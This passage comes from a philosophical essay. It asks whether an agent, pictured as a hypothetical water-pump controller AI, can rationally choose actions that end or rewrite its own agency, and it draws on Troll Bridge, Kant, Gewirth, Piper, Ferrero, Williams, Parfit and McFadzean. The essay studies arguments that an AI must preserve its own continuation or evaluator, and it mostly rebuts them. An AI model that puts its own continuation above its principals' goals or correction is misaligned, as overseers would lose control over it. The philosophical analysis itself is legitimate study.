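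Another dispute is whether the agent should reason as if it could control the consistency of arithmetic. It decides whether to cross the bridge as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent, although crossing cannot change arithmetic. Demski reports that some supporters of proof-based decision theory think the agent is right to reason this way. He regards this dispute as the crux for the proof-based version.

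One commenter defended the agent by comparing its action to a rolling ball. If the ball both stopped and kept rolling, arithmetic would be inconsistent, so in that sense the consistency of arithmetic depends on the ball. Demski replied that the agent can prove that no statement is both true and false, so it is certain that the ball will not do both. It is unsure only whether its theory of arithmetic is consistent. Another commenter suggested that the agent's conclusion is correct for an observer. Someone who knew the agent's program and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent should consider only what its crossing would cause.

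Demski compares the problem to the Smoking Lesion, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. A lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Evidential decision theory advises against smoking anyway, because smoking is evidence of having the lesion. In Troll Bridge, inconsistency takes the place of the lesion, because it would make the agent cross and would also make the troll blow up the bridge. Troll Bridge is worse, since medical statistics could support the link between smoking and the lesion, whereas the agent believes that crossing is bad only because it accepts a proof that relies on its accepting that proof.

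### Reasoners with limited time

One commenter suggested that an agent with sensible doubts about its own consistency would cross, since the expected utility is positive. Demski answered that a proof still holds for an uncertain agent, and that finding it removes the agent's doubt.

The commenter then raised the better objection that "provable" is ambiguous. If it means provable in Peano arithmetic, a limited agent may not have found the proof and could still cross because it expects to gain. The step from "B is provable" to "B is true" then fails. If "provable" means provable by the agent's own search, the search covers only finitely many proofs, so the ordinary version of Löb's theorem does not apply.

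Demski replied that a limited prover can still use a version of Löb's theorem about itself, given some further assumptions, although nothing guarantees that its search will find the right proof. Eisenstat's original example supports Demski's reply for agents that rely on proofs. If the agent can search proofs up to length *n*, the proof that the risky action turns out badly grows in length only with the logarithm of *n*, so it fits well within the limit when *n* is large. Any proof that the action turns out well must be longer than *n*, because the agent would act on a shorter one.

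Another commenter proposed that the agent stop thinking before it reaches the proof. But the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its beliefs are least reliable. Demski prefers an agent that learns the consequences of its actions by taking them, and that trusts this experience even where it conflicts with what logic implies. Such an agent could learn to cross bridges, but it could not learn about Sacrifice this way because it can try Sacrifice only once.

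### Gaifman's ban on circular reasons

Two decades before the troll example, the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed a general rule against this kind of reasoning. In *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* (1999), he represents a decision as "I make A true, for reasons R". His acyclicity principle allows R to refer to A but not, directly or indirectly, to the agent's choosing A.

Gaifman illustrates this with a man called Adam, who can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $10 each. A perfectly reliable Mr Z promises him a further $100 if he acts irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, so it should earn the bonus. But taking one box to earn $100 would be rational, so it earns no bonus. Adam then considers taking both boxes as the irrational choice, and the same thing happens. Gaifman concludes that Adam cannot use the promise in his deliberation, and that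 he should ignore it and take the $20.

In a less artificial example, Clive asks Eve for a loan. Eve values the outcome at 13 if he repays it with interest, 7 if he repays it without interest and −16 if he never repays it. Refusing is worth 0. Cassandra, who predicts behaviour well, warns that Clive is unreliable and adds that Eve will lend him the money anyway. Eve averages her own probabilities with Cassandra's:

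| Outcome | Eve's probability | Cassandra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid with interest | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Repaid without interest | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Never repaid | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If Cassandra's opinion has a weight of 0.8, lending has an expected utility of −0.86, so Eve should refuse. But refusing would prove Cassandra's second prediction wrong. If that lowers her weight to 0.7, the expected utility of lending rises to 0.36, and Eve should lend. Lending would then prove Cassandra right and raise her weight again. Gaifman avoids this circularity by barring Eve from using her own choice as evidence about the expert who is guiding it, so she refuses the loan.

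The principle has one exception, for choices that send a message. Someone may meet a friend at the airport so that the friend will know they chose to come. This reason refers to the choice, but only as something the friend will believe.

Gaifman also gives a version for probabilities. If an agent judges that its choice has no bearing on some event, it must treat the two as independent. The consistency of arithmetic seems to be such an event. An agent that followed the rule would therefore give arithmetic the same chance of being inconsistent whether it crossed or stayed. With a 0.1 per cent chance of inconsistency, crossing the original bridge would be worth 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × 10 = 9.98, so the agent would cross.

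Most people want this answer, but we can't tell from the rule how to build an agent that reaches it. Someone must first decide which events the choice has no bearing on, and Gaifman admits this can be difficult. A supporter of proof-based decision theory who thinks the agent controls the consistency of arithmetic would reject the first step of the calculation.

### Predicting one's own choice

Gaifman's principle supports a stronger claim by the philosopher Isaac Levi, who held that agents cannot know what they will choose while they are still deliberating, because knowing would end the deliberation. For the same reason, they cannot rule out an option and still regard it as available. Wolfgang Spohn went further, holding that agents should not assign any probability to their own choices. Gaifman derives both claims from his principle, because an estimate of how likely one is to choose A refers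 to choosing A.

Levi's view is a problem for the exclusion argument. If the controller already knows that it will not choose Sacrifice, then Sacrifice is not one of the options it is deliberating about, and it has nothing to exclude. If Sacrifice is still an option, the controller cannot use "I would never choose that" as a premise.

There are good reasons to doubt that self-prediction is impossible. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent which knows its own program and all the consequences of what it knows must also know its own action. They add that people offered $5 or $10 know they will take the $10, and can still see that taking the $5 would be worse. Gaifman could reply that these people have finished deliberating. He treats someone who estimates the chance of accepting a job as having handed the decision to a partner who acts on feeling. That preserves the claim that self-prediction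 is impossible, but it looks more like a redescription of self-prediction than an argument against it.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, Ellery Eells argued that an agent that knows itself well enough will usually avoid the mistakes that evidential decision theory otherwise encourages. They offer a case that his defence does not cover. A trading program may face a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly sends it a message asking for $100 million. She sends the message only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or if there is a scandal and it will refuse. The program reasons that refusing would mean there is a scandal, so it pays, although paying has no effect on whether a scandal has occurred.

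So the ban on self-prediction is probably too strong, and a narrower rule is enough for Troll Bridge. An agent may predict its choice as long as it does not treat the prediction as one of the action's effects.

### How an exclusion rule can forbid everything

The same distinction applies to two reasons a defender of exclusion might give. Gaifman's principle allows the reason "This action would destroy my evaluator" because it describes an effect of the action. "Only an incoherent agent would choose this action" is forbidden because it describes the act of choosing. A controller that accepts the permitted reason still has to compare the loss of its evaluator with 40 extra units of water, and it may choose Sacrifice.

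The forbidden reason can do serious harm if it becomes a rule. Suppose the pump controller excludes any action if it can prove that choosing that action would make it incoherent, and that it counts as incoherent if it chooses an action this rule excludes. Let C be the statement "if I choose Continue, I am incoherent".

1. Suppose C is provable. Then the rule excludes Continue.
2. If the controller chose Continue anyway, it would be choosing an excluded action, so it would be incoherent.
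3. So if C is provable, C is true. The controller can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can prove C.
4. The rule therefore excludes Continue.

The proof does not depend on what Continue does, so the same steps exclude every other action. The controller then has no options left, and the town has no instructions for its pumps, even though no action has damaged anything.

McFadzean's test K avoids this trap as long as it examines only the state that a change produces. The agent falls into the trap if it also counts breaking its own exclusions as evidence of incoherence and uses that evidence to decide what to exclude. An engineer can prevent this by defining damage to the evaluator independently of the controller's rule, for example as a failure to tell a full reservoir from an empty one. Continue would pass that test and Rewrite would fail it, regardless of what the controller could prove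 about the kind of agent that would choose either action.

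## Philosophical arguments that agency cannot reject itself

The pump controller can use a test for damage to identify which actions would wreck its evaluator, but the test doesn't show that choosing one of them is contradictory. Immanuel Kant and several recent philosophers have looked for the contradiction in agency itself, in what anyone who acts must already accept.

### Three kinds of contradiction

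A *logical* contradiction is the clearest kind. For example, a controller that ranks 60 units of water above 100 and also ranks 100 above 60 cannot choose according to both preferences.

In a *practical* contradiction, an act defeats its own aim, as when a controller opens every valve to raise the pressure at the taps, knowing that this will lower the pressure. Rewrite involves such a contradiction for a controller that wants as much water as possible, because it delivers only 5 units. Sacrifice doesn't, because its 100 units are what the controller wants.

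In a *presuppositional* contradiction, an act destroys something that acting requires. Sacrifice and Rewrite both do this, but whether it amounts to a contradiction depends on timing. Someone who says aloud "I am not speaking" contradicts themselves by speaking, but they can say "I am about to stop speaking" without contradiction, even though saying it requires the speech they are about to give up. Sacrifice resembles the second remark. To show that it is contradictory, a philosopher has to explain why an agent must keep afterwards what it needs while it acts.

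### Kant's two arguments

Kant tested his moral theory on the question of whether people may end their own lives. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he asks whether a person's maxim, the principle they act on, could be a universal law of nature. In this case, the maxim is to shorten one's life, out of self-love, when it promises more suffering than pleasure. Kant argues that the function of self-love is to promote life, so a system of nature in which it also destroyed life would contradict itself. The maxim therefore fails the test.

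The usual objection is that the contradiction comes entirely from the claim about function. Without that claim, the law describes a possible world in which people live until a certain condition holds. Even if self-love has a function, it could have different effects in different conditions without contradiction, just as a thermostat turns a boiler on in a cold room and off in a warm one. The argument is also limited to self-love, so it doesn't apply to someone who acts for the sake of others, or to a controller that acts for the sake of water.

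Kant's second argument, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), starts from the premise that only a being capable of morality can have obligations. He says that to destroy this "subject of morality" in oneself is to remove morality from the world as far as one can, although morality is an end in itself. He adds that nobody could have permission to withdraw from all obligation, since that would be permission to act as if no permission were needed.

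This argument is closer to the exclusion argument, but it starts from a claim about value. Someone who denies that morality is an end in itself may be wrong, but they need not be contradicting themselves. The claim also may not support Kant's conclusion. If the aim is to keep morality in the world, one moral agent might do more for that aim by dying to save several others. Kantians reply that we should respect ends in themselves, and that adding them up is not a way to respect them. They must then show that giving up one's life is always disrespectful, and Kant left open whether it is wrong to accept certain death to save one's country.

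His point about permission is no stronger. Obligations can allow for their own ending, as when a treasurer must finish the accounts but may then resign. And a person who no longer exists isn't using a permission to ignore obligations, because nobody is left to have obligations.

### Korsgaard on what makes an action one's own

Christine Korsgaard develops a different Kantian idea in *Self-Constitution* (2009). She asks what makes a movement something I do rather than something that happens in me. If my thirst simply moves my arm towards a glass, I have done nothing. For the action to be mine, I as a whole must decide whether to act on the thirst, and she argues that I can do this only by following a principle. Someone who obeyed each impulse as it came, with no principle connecting one occasion to the next, would be just a heap of impulses.

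*Constitutivism* holds that principles of practical reason bind agents because following them is part of being an agent. Korsgaard compares agents to houses. A house that lets in the rain is a bad house by a standard that comes with being a house.

Korsgaard's standard concerns how an agent acts and has little bearing on how long it must last. If the controller chooses Sacrifice on the principle of delivering as much water as possible, it acts as a single agent until its power runs out. The case would be different if a faulty circuit drained the reserve, because nobody would have chosen that. In her comparison, the standards for a good house likewise require a builder to keep the rain out but don't forbid anyone to demolish the house.

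Her theory does explain what the controller would lose in Rewrite. Its pumps and valves would still move afterwards, but no principle would connect the movements, so they would not be its actions. However, the controller would still have been a unified agent when it decided to install the new evaluator.

### Gewirth on valuing the conditions of agency

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to prove that every agent must value the conditions of its agency, whatever else it wants. Speaking for itself, the agent must accept each step or deny that it is an agent:

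1. I act for some purpose.
2. So I regard that purpose as good, at least enough to act for it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all. (Well-being here includes life, health and the basic abilities that action requires.)
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must claim a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
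6. I claim this right because I am an agent, so I must grant it to every other agent.

Critics have focused on step 5. I can need something, and want others to let me keep it, without believing that they owe it to me. But the exclusion argument depends on step 4, particularly on what "necessary good" means, and doesn't require any claim about other people.

Steps 1 to 3 show that an agent needs these conditions as a means to its purposes. A driver must value petrol in the same sense, since no journey is possible without it, but every journey uses some up. To exclude Sacrifice, Gewirth would need a stronger version of step 4, in which the agent must value *keeping* its agency above any purpose it could achieve by giving it up. This stronger step doesn't follow, because the means got their value from the purposes.

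A defender might point out that agents usually have many purposes and can't foresee them all, so they should be reluctant to give up agency, which every purpose requires. That is a good reason to count future losses carefully, but the controller's figures for Sacrifice already include all the water it could have delivered later.

### Piper's "literal self-preservation"

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, Adrian Piper (2013) attributes to every unified agent a "highest-order disposition to literal self-preservation". Piper means a disposition to preserve the self's rational unity, not an instinct to stay alive.

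An agent's experiences, including its aims, must make sense to it. They must not contradict one another, and the agent must be able to recognise each as an instance of concepts it already has, up to the concept of an experience it is having. If too many experiences didn't make sense in this way, the agent could no longer regard them as its own or act on them coherently. The disposition screens out experiences and aims that threaten this unity.

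Piper illustrates the idea with a Henry James story about a Roman count who digs up a pagan statue and feels compelled to worship it every night. The rites are harmless, and he has the money and freedom to continue them. But they make no sense given the rest of his life as a modern European, so he lets his wife bury the statue again.

Piper distinguishes bodily survival from literal self-preservation. She argues that we value the first only as a means to the second, because injury causes pain and pain overwhelms the self. She notes that people who have had laughing gas, or minor surgery under local anaesthetic, may agree that they cared much less about their bodies at the time. This is thin evidence, because a patient who feels nothing still wants the surgeon to leave the healthy knee alone so that they can use it afterwards.

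Agents can want to survive physically, but according to Piper, they cannot have literal self-preservation as a desire or an end, because a being must already be unified before it can desire anything or adopt any end. She says of the disposition to literal self-preservation that "at no point is it the object of a choice", since every choice presupposes it. The disposition limits which choices an agent can make but doesn't produce any particular choice.

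Even if an agent cannot choose its own unity, it can still choose an action that ends that unity, though a defender of exclusion might infer otherwise. The controller chooses whether to drain its power reserve, and draining it results in the loss of the controller's unity. Similarly, the controller's clock must be running whenever it makes a choice, but it can still choose an action that stops the clock.

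Piper also allows that agents can strengthen their own unity. Someone can decide to become more consistent, for instance by keeping a journal or comparing today's choices with earlier ones, if they are already unified enough to make that decision. If an agent can deliberately strengthen its unity, it is hard to see why it couldn't deliberately end it.

One passage gives exclusion more support. Piper writes that a unified agent is disposed, above all, to act in ways that preserve its capacity for agency. If that means the agent prefers futures in which it keeps this capacity, the controller will refuse Sacrifice. But such a preference is an end, and Piper denies that the disposition is an end. The disposition makes more sense as a filter that rejects aims that conflict with the rest of what the agent thinks and wants. The aim of delivering 100 units easily passes this filter. Rewrite would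 fail if the controller chose it to get a reading of 1,000, because that aim conflicts with caring only about water.

Piper is also describing how a unified agent tends to behave in the ideal case. Even if such an agent never acted against the disposition, doing so would not necessarily be a contradiction.

### Enoch's shmagent

Even if one of these philosophers has correctly identified the principles every agent must follow, we can still ask why anyone should be an agent. David Enoch (2006) raises this question in *Agency, shmagency* by imagining a *shmagent*, which closely resembles an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to agency. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it cannot act without trying to constitute itself, it answers that it is happy to perform "shmactions" instead.

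The objection draws an analogy between agency and games. The rules of chess bind only people who have some reason to play, which the rules themselves cannot supply. If agency is similar, its norms bind only those who have an independent reason to be agents. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes constitutivism as a family of views that ground norms in what is constitutive of agency. His objection applies to the whole family, because for any proposed aim, we can imagine a being that doesn't care about it.

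Luca Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it includes every other activity, since playing chess, giving up chess and wondering whether to play are all things that agents do. Second, no one can step outside agency to assess it. Someone can stop playing chess while deciding whether to play, but deciding whether to be an agent involves weighing reasons, which is itself an exercise of agency.

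This leaves the shmagent with no position from which to object. If it is really arguing, it is an agent, and if it is only making the right noises, Ferrero says, it is no more of a threat than a parrot that has learned to recite the objection. It doesn't help the shmagent to claim that it is only pretending to be an agent, as a person might pretend to play chess without playing it, because only an agent can pretend.

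The philosopher David Velleman gave a similar reply to the worry that agency would be judged by its own standards, and Ferrero builds on it. The rules of chess settle which moves are legal, whether or not anyone has a reason to play. Similarly, the standards of agency settle what counts as a good reason for acting, and an agent can apply them to the question of whether to remain an agent. Ferrero concludes that this isn't viciously circular, but he also says that nothing guarantees an answer in favour of remaining one.

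Enoch thinks the reply misses the point, because the challenge is a problem for us, given our own commitments, whether or not a shmagent could exist and state its case. He describes himself as a grudging patriot who is moved by the flag and the national team but thinks he shouldn't be. He has tried to stop caring and failed, but that doesn't show that he ought to care.

Enoch is right that being unable to escape something is not a reason to approve of it, but Ferrero doesn't claim that it is. He argues that nobody can challenge agency from outside, and he accepts that an agent can still ask from inside whether it has reason to remain an agent. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* (2018) goes further and argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they have no reason to be agents. If so, constitutivism could be correct and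 still give the controller no reason to keep its evaluator.

### Deciding to stop

Inescapability, as Ferrero defends it, means that anyone who is deliberating is an agent at that time. If D(t) means "deliberates at time *t*" and A(t) means "is an agent at time *t*", the claim is

D(t) → A(t)

To exclude Sacrifice, a defender needs the much stronger claim that anyone who deliberates at *t* must choose so that A also holds later, because the formula doesn't cover later times. Similarly, a committee has to be in session to vote to dissolve itself, but that is not a reason to vote against dissolving it.

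Ferrero says explicitly that agents can leave agency on purpose, either temporarily, as when they take steps to fall asleep, or permanently. While an agent considers leaving, it is still looking for a good enough reason, as the standards of agency require. If it decides to leave, it must remain an agent long enough to carry out the decision. Ferrero sees the same structure in cases like Parfit's robbery, in which a man has good reason to make himself irrational for a while. He distinguishes such an agent from the defective agents Korsgaard criticises, whose commitment to their own unity is unacceptably conditional.

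The comparison with chess has a weakness. A player who resigns loses, so the aim of the game counts against resigning, and agency may also have an aim that counts against stopping. Whether it does depends on what the aim is. Velleman proposes self-understanding, which means roughly that agents try to do what makes sense to them. That aim doesn't count against sacrifice by a controller whose goal is water, because the sacrifice makes sense given that goal.

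A constitutivist could instead say that agents necessarily aim at their own survival. Stopping would then defeat that aim, but the definition would exclude far too much. It would exclude the pump controller, even though the controller predicts the results of its actions, compares 60 units with 100 and acts on the comparison. It would also exclude Mao's existentially indifferent agent, which would do the same but gives its own survival no separate value. The shmagent objection would then apply, since the controller could lack any reason to be an agent in that sense. Ferrero wouldn't dispute this objection, because he defends agency in general and accepts that a shmagent might have a fair complaint against a particular account of it.

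Ferrero does find one paradox about rejecting agency. If an agent discovers that it has no reason to be an agent, it seems rationally required to stop responding to reasons immediately. But any step it took to stop would be an intentional action in response to a reason, which is what it should already have stopped doing. Ferrero thinks this casts some doubt on whether the question "Should I be an agent?" is legitimate.

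This is the closest thing here to a real presuppositional contradiction, but it arises only if an agent has a conclusive reason against acting for even one more moment. An agent that merely lacks a reason to be an agent isn't required to stop, just as people don't have to give up a hobby they have no particular reason to pursue. Even an agent with a conclusive reason against acting could comply as far as possible by ending its agency as quickly as it can, just as someone standing on a freshly painted floor may have to take a few more steps to get off it.

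In any case, the controller concludes only that one last action would deliver 40 more units than carrying on, not that it should never have been an agent. Ferrero regards questions about leaving agency in the future as "perfectly in order".

### Williams on reasons to go on living

If agency doesn't require its own continuation, a reason to continue has to come from something the agent cares about. *The Makropulos Case* (1973), Bernard Williams's essay on whether living forever would be desirable, explains how desires can provide such a reason. We have many of our desires only on the assumption that we will be alive. People who expect to go on living want warm houses and healthy teeth, but these desires don't give them a reason to go on living, just as wanting a good seat doesn't give anyone a reason to go to the theatre.

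Other desires don't rest on that assumption. A person may want to finish a book or see their children grow up, and these desires give them a reason to stay alive. Williams called them *categorical* desires. Kant used the word for requirements that bind people whatever they want, whereas a person might not have had the desires Williams describes.

The controller's preference for a cool processor is conditional, because it matters only while the processor is running. Its desire for the town to have water is categorical, because it doesn't depend on the controller still running. That desire usually favours continuing, but in the Sacrifice case it favours stopping. So a categorical desire supports survival only if the agent has to survive to satisfy it, as the controller would if it wanted to be the one supplying the water.

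Suppose the controller also wants to finish its own study of leaks in the pipes, and values this as much as 50 units of water. Continue is then worth 60 + 50 = 110, and Sacrifice is still worth 100, so the controller has good reason to continue. If the study were worth only 30 units, Continue would be worth 90 and the controller would choose Sacrifice. Wanting to finish the study gives the controller a reason to continue, but other things it values can outweigh that reason.

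Williams believed that someone who lived forever would eventually run out of categorical desires. But having none now doesn't give an agent a reason to stop. It lacks one kind of reason to continue, but may have others, such as people or projects that still depend on it. Human desires also fade and return, and people form new ones they could not have predicted, so a person who feels none now has poor evidence about what they will want later.

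## Which future counts as the same agent

The pump controller can predict exactly which machines will be running next week and what each will do, and still not know whether any of them will be the same agent as itself. The exclusion argument requires an answer to this question, because a working evaluator that belongs to another agent doesn't count as preserving the controller's agency. Salib set the question aside when he asked whether an AI would want to improve itself, and the tiling theorems take as given which later agent is the earlier one's future self.

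### Four criteria and five cases

On the physical criterion, a later controller is the same agent if it runs on the same hardware. It remains the same agent if engineers occasionally replace a worn part, but moving the program to a new machine ends the agent.

Psychological continuity depends on memories, intentions and habits of thought. Today's controller remembers much of yesterday and carries out plans it made then, and yesterday's controller was linked to the day before in the same way. The agent lasts as long as this chain of overlapping links continues, even if the latest controller remembers nothing of the first day.

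The evaluator criterion requires only that the later controller rank futures the same way as the present one. The last criterion, approved descent, requires the later evaluator to come from the present one through a series of changes, each approved by the evaluator in place at the time. McFadzean's diachronic authorship is a version of approved descent.

Suppose that the controller itself chooses each of these actions, and that every one of them leaves at least one working evaluator in the town:

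- *Pause:* It shuts down for a month, and then the engineers restart it with everything intact.
- *Move:* It copies its program and records to a new machine and then deletes the original.
- *Gradual rewriting:* It replaces a little of its program and records every week on the same hardware. After five years, it remembers nothing of its first year and values low electricity bills instead of water.
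- *Handover:* It builds a successor with the same evaluator but none of its records, and shuts down.
- *Split:* It copies its program and records to two new machines, one at each end of town, and the old machine shuts down.

"Yes" in the table means that the criterion counts a later controller as the same agent.

| Case | Same hardware | Psychological continuity | Same evaluator | Approved descent |
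|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gradual rewriting | Yes | Yes, through overlapping links | No | Yes |
| Handover | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Split | No | Yes, with both | Yes, in both | Yes, to both |

Suppose Move would deliver 90 units of water and Continue 60. On the physical criterion, Move ends the agent, so a controller that follows the exclusion argument refuses it and the town gets 60. On any of the other three criteria, the controller may choose Move, and the town gets 90. Psychological continuity rules out Handover but permits gradual rewriting, while the evaluator criterion does the reverse. The controller's predictions are the same under all four criteria, so an accurate self-model isn't enough to establish premise 2, and the controller also needs a criterion of identity.

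The evaluator criterion causes further trouble because it counts any identical spare as the same agent, so it allows Sacrifice whenever the engineers keep a spare running.

Approved descent allows all five actions because the controller chose them all. Had the engineers moved the program without asking, the criterion would count a machine with exactly the same contents as a different agent. The criterion is also circular as a guide to choice. Under the exclusion argument, the controller should approve a change only if the later controller will be the same agent, but on this criterion the later controller is the same agent partly because the controller approved the change. Whether the controller approves or refuses Handover, its decision will therefore count as right. McFadzean's other tests, such as semantic fidelity, would have to rule actions out instead.

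### Parfit on splitting

*Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) discusses a case in which surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body. Both resulting people have the original person's character and seem to remember that person's life. Parfit's argument also applies to Split, where A is the old controller and B and C are the new ones.

1. If the engineers had started only B, then by psychological continuity B would be the same agent as A. The same goes for C.
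2. B and C are not the same agent as each other. They run in different places and may soon disagree.
3. If A were the same agent as B and also the same agent as C, B and C would be the same agent. So A cannot be both.
4. Nothing favours B over C, so A is neither.
5. But A's relation to B is just what it would have been if C had never started, and in that case it would have given A everything worth wanting in survival.
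6. So what matters in survival is that relation, and identity does not matter in itself.

This is awkward for an exclusion argument that relies on identity. Suppose Split would deliver 120 units, because each machine can look after its own end of town, and starting B alone would deliver 90. On that argument, the controller must refuse Split because it would cease to exist, but it may start B alone. If it chose Split and a power cut stopped C from starting, however, it would not have ceased to exist after all. Whether A had destroyed itself would then depend on an event at the far end of town that makes no difference to B.

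A defender can drop identity and require only that some later controller be psychologically continuous with this one. Split is then allowed, but the sharp line that exclusion needs is harder to draw. Parfit (1973) observes in *Later selves and moral principles* that most of us seem to think any future person must be either us or someone else. He compares this to the question of what makes something a person, where the underlying properties, such as rationality, come in degrees. Psychological connections do too. If the controller replaces 10 per cent of its remaining original records every month, it keeps 0.9¹², or about 28 per cent, of them after a year and about 8 per cent after two. No month stands out as the one in which the old controller ended. The designer could pick a cut-off, but that would be another threshold like McFadzean's ε.

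### Replies to Parfit

The philosopher David Lewis tried to keep both ideas, that continuity matters and that identity matters. On his view, B and C both existed from the start and shared a single machine until the split, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Every later controller is then identical to one that existed before the split, and no controller ends. His view implies that the number of controllers in the pump house today depends on what the engineers do next year, which is strange but not contradictory.

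Parfit (1976), in *Lewis, Perry, and what matters*, answers that continuity and identity can't always coincide, because continuity comes in degrees and can hold between one thing and many, while identity is all-or-nothing and one-to-one. Suppose C breaks down just after the split and B runs for years. On Lewis's view, there were two controllers before the split, and C ended almost immediately after it. But before the split they shared all their thoughts, including any wish to survive, and B's future seems to satisfy that wish. If so, C's wish is satisfied by the future of a different controller.

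A defender of Lewis could say that a shared wish has to be plural, such as "let at least one of us survive". Agents with such wishes may be possible. The philosopher Luke Roelofs argues that agents in certain relations could rely on the concept "we" instead of "I", without knowing which member of the group they are. But a wish that at least one of us survive is not a wish for any particular agent's survival, so the defender would be conceding much of what Parfit wanted.

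Lewis's view also makes Move harder for a defender of exclusion. If the copy runs beside the original for a minute before the deletion, two controllers were sharing the machine all along, and the deletion ends one of them. If the original stops when the copy starts, there was only one controller all along. So the exclusion argument would rule out the first procedure but not the second.

I think a more modest reply is stronger. It accepts that when someone splits, what matters can be preserved without identity. But humans don't split, so they can go on caring about identity and add an exception for a case they will never face. This is reasonable for a person but much less useful for the controller, because engineers copy programs all the time, and the exception would apply whenever they ran a backup copy.

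### Whether "this agent" picks anything out

McFadzean thinks Parfit stopped too early. According to *From Parfit to Invariance* (2025), which introduces two of McFadzean's papers, Parfit weakened egoism but left room for a special concern for one's own future. McFadzean claims that an agent that can model copies of itself cannot coherently value its own survival as an end in itself, because "me" and "this agent" don't refer to a fixed thing to value. He compares "me" to the origin of a coordinate system, which physicists can put anywhere.

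McFadzean (2025), in *I.3 — Representation Invariance and Anti-Egoism*, gives the formal version. Let V(h) be the value of a history *h*, and let π be a relabelling that exchanges the names of two things without changing any prediction. A coherent agent must satisfy

V(h) = V(π · h)

Suppose two controllers, A and B, are identical in every respect the model can describe, and only one will survive. An egoist sets V(h) = 1 if "this agent" survives and 0 otherwise. If A survives, the value is 1 when "this agent" means A and 0 when it means B. The physical facts are the same in both cases, so McFadzean concludes that the egoist is valuing a label.

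McFadzean's relabelling changes more than he admits. Suppose one of the two controllers is in a north pump house and the other is in a south pump house, and the northern one is doing the valuing and will survive. If we swap their names, the northern controller becomes "B", but it is still doing the valuing and still survives, so the value stays at 1. McFadzean gets 0 because he swaps the names but leaves "this agent" tied to the name "A", which now belongs to the southern controller. Similarly, in physics, someone who moves the origin of a coordinate system must also recalculate the observer's position, and the distance from the observer to the reservoir then stays the same.

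We can write the egoist's valuation as V(h, c), where *c* is the agent doing the valuing. It passes the test if we relabel everything:

V(π · h, π · c) = V(h, c)

McFadzean's condition leaves out *c*, so it requires value to depend on the history alone. That rules out selfish preferences by assumption, when he had to show that they are incoherent. The northern controller values this history at 1 and the southern one values it at 0, but both can be coherent because they are two agents who want different things. A controller that doesn't know which pump house it is in can give each possibility a probability of one half and value the history at 0.5.

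His argument about the future is stronger. Before Split, the controller can refer to itself as the one now thinking, but it has no similar way to single out B rather than C. McFadzean (2025), in *I.3.1 — Against the Recovery of Egoism*, considers six attempts to rescue egoism. The first identifies "me" with a continuous causal process. He replies that the process leads to both B and C, so an agent that cares only about B has added a preference that the continuity doesn't justify. He argues that appeals to the original machine, its location or its hardware also fail, because a better model of the world may show that the supposedly unique feature is shared or depends on how one describes the history.

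An egoist can respond by caring about every later controller that continues the current one. McFadzean counts that as giving up egoism, and on his narrow definition it is. But this response shows only that selfish preferences need a rule for splits, just as a will that leaves a house to "my niece" needs another clause if there are two nieces.

Another of the six attempts dismisses copies as too far-fetched to worry about. McFadzean answers that a coherent valuation has to cope with any case that has some probability of happening. But his own evaluation function leaves a future without a kernel unvalued, and if that is allowed, an egoist could leave splits unvalued too. Crisp (2013), in *Are egoism and consequentialism self-refuting?*, defends egoism against a separate charge from Jonathan Dancy and concludes that, properly stated, it does not refute itself.

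Even a successful argument against egoism would not help with Sacrifice. McFadzean says that his result leaves the content of an agent's goals open, so a paperclip maximiser may go on caring only about paperclips. Similarly, the pump controller's goal counts water from any source and does not refer to the controller. If anything, the argument makes exclusion harder to defend, because a controller that must not give itself special status has little reason to rule out losing its own evaluator while an equally good one is running next door.

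### Descent from which evaluator?

McFadzean's kernel nevertheless includes diachronic authorship, which *Key Concepts*, a glossary in the AI-written notes, defines as the later state being "an authored continuation of the evaluating agent". This sounds like identity under another name, though *Structural Alignment I* denies that it is. The requirement at least avoids Parfit's problem, because one evaluator can have two descendants, so Split satisfies it.

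But the requirement brings back "this agent". If the northern controller considers an action that would end its own line and leave the southern one running, the test K returns 0, because no descendant of *this* evaluator would remain. If the names are then swapped the way McFadzean swapped them, with "this evaluator" still tied to the old name, K returns 1, and an action that had no value now has one. So if the swap discredits egoism, it also discredits his own test. *The Axionic Constitution* lists both severing diachronic identity and introducing indexical privilege (special status for whatever "me" refers to) among the changes that destroy the kernel.

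He could say that the rule is general because it requires every agent to leave a descendant of its own. The rule then names no particular agent, so relabelling the agents doesn't affect it. But "every agent values its own survival" is just as general, so this argument would defend egoism equally well. He could instead accept the southern controller as good enough, but then the northern one may choose Sacrifice whenever an equivalent controller remains. He could also say that authorship is a condition for making choices rather than a value. That doesn't avoid the difficulty, because K determines which actions have values at all.

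In *IX.1 — Authority Beyond Persistence* (January 2026), McFadzean drops the assumption that the same system continues over time and asks whether authority can still pass from one system to another. A town could use an answer to decide whether Handover's successor may run the pumps, without first settling whether it is the same agent as the old controller. The exclusion argument requires settling that question, because it depends on whether the old controller has ended.

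### When an agent can edit the test

So far the criterion has stayed fixed while the controller changed. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, considers systems that can also rewrite the standards by which they recognise later versions of themselves. The paper represents a system's state as a vector, a change as an operator U, and a criterion of identity as an operator Π that keeps the part that matters for identity and sets the rest to zero. A change preserves the criterion if the order of the two operations makes no difference:

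UΠ = ΠU

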